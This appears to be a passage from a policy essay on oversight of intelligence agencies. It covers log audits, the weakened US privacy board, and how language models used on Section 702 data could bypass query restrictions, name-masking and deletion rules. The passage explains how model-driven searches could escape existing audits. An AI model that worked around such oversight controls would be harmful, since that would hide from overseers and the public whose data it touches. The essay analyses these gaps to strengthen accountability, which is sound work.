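The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy, is the American body best suited to checking whether human review is working, but it has been weakened. According to James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, President Trump fired two of its members without cause, and the dispute was still in court in November 2026. The removals in January 2025 left the board without a quorum, and it is unclear whether it has regained one. Even a full board would find it hard to criticise agencies freely if the president could dismiss its members at will.

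### Reading the logs

The best public example of an overseer examining what staff did, instead of what their policies required, concerns database searches rather than labels. Patel recounts that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises some American surveillance, found "persistent and widespread" violations by the FBI. FBI staff had searched for people arrested during protests and for political donors. Analysts who search this data for an American leave a record of each search term, which an auditor can check.

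*Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* (Vieth and Wetzling, 2019) proposes making such checks routine by giving overseers direct access to agencies' systems, which only a minority of European oversight bodies had in 2019. An overseer could then scan filtered databases for phone numbers that the filter should have removed, run software to look for suspicious patterns in search logs, and spot boilerplate justifications in warrant applications.

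The same methods would work for human review. A program could find reviewers who accept 300 flags in an hour, paste the same reason into every file, or uphold far more flags late in a shift. It could also find labels that went into a report without anyone having opened the source record. Auditors would still have to read some files, because a log shows that an analyst opened the register but not whether the analyst understood it. Vieth and Wetzling see their tools as an addition to traditional inspections, not a replacement.

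A complete log of whom an agency has examined, and why, would be valuable to a hostile service and intrusive for everyone named in it. But without one, an agency may not know who has seen what. In July 2026, responding to CTIVD findings on bulk datasets, AIVD and MIVD (2026) described a new application that will automatically limit data access to the duration of an analyst's permission. They also promised to extend their internal logging.

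### When a language model does the searching

Language models complicate this kind of oversight because many rules assume that a person types a search and reads the results. The American debate centres on two powers. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including messages from Americans in contact with them. The government had nearly 350,000 targets under Section 702 in 2025. Executive Order 12333 permits bulk collection overseas without court supervision.

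Patel argues that language models weaken three protections for Americans in Section 702 data. Restrictions apply when an analyst enters a name, email address or other identifier for an American. A model searches by meaning, so a question about who is organising a protest could bring up a particular American even though nobody entered their name. The log would show the question but no search for that person.

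Agencies also replace Americans' names in reports with labels such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name must make a formal request. A model given several reports might infer the person's identity from the details, leaving no request to audit.

The third protection is a time limit. Agencies must generally delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official determines in writing that it has intelligence value. A model could draft the written justifications in large numbers. An official who signed 500 in an eight-hour day would have less than a minute for each. A low rejection rate would be as ambiguous as Office B's.

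Patel argues from what models can do because agencies have disclosed little about how they use them on this data, and any court analysis is classified. A post by the campaign group Restore the Fourth, *Why bother querying FISA databases when you can prompt instead*, quotes press reports that the AI company Anthropic told the Pentagon it was willing to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under the Act. This is evidence that Anthropic offered its technology, but not that the NSA used it. In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman (2026) credits the Office of the Director of National Intelligence with taking a first step in November 2024, when it issued interim guidance applying the existing rules to foundation models, but asks how database rules can govern systems that do not work like databases.

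The search problem looks the easiest to fix. Software can record each message that a model retrieves, so a rule could apply whenever the model retrieves an American's communications, whatever the analyst typed. The log would be much longer, and auditors would have to sample it. Masking is harder to protect, because the model may infer a name from facts that the analyst is allowed to read. Patel wants Congress to require agencies to show that all three rules still work when they use models.

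Supporters of Section 702 also have a serious case. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, credits the programme with helping to foil terrorist plots and catch spies. Congress let the law lapse in June 2026, but collection can continue under existing court certifications until March 2027, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026). Lawmakers could therefore write rules for AI models into the law's replacement.

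### The case for secrecy and internal checks

Agencies argue that they can be accountable without being open. In its *Public Report 2025*, Canada's security service, CSIS, says that even when it cannot discuss its actions, it remains answerable to Parliament and "under constant review". In 2024, an advisory group urged Canadian agencies to publish detailed descriptions of their AI. meadowlakeNOW reported that CSIS and the country's signals intelligence agency agreed that transparency mattered but said their security mandates limited it. Some disclosure has proved possible. CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026) described a planned CSIS trial of transcription and translation tools.

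Internal compliance staff also hold the clearances, may know the languages, and can correct a file the same afternoon, while outside inspectors visit occasionally. IPCO, whose inspectors had access to the agencies, found that every British intelligence agency puts significant effort into "a strong culture of compliance". But a good compliance record is weak evidence that the labels are accurate.

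The objection to relying on internal checks is that secrecy also covers the overseers' work. IPCO is now exempt from Britain's freedom of information law, though the commissioner has promised to stay as open as security allows. Much of its expert panel's advice is too sensitive to release, according to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page. Testifying for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) warned that the public might never learn of AI systems' mistakes and fabrications. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accused the Trump administration of breaking the law to conceal its misuse of Section 702.

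The software's miss rate should probably stay secret, because a terrorist group could benefit from learning that the software overlooks half the group's couriers. The share of accepted labels that auditors find to be wrong would help such a group much less. An overseer with access could draw a sample of accepted labels itself and publish the share that were wrong, along with the sample size and the type of label.
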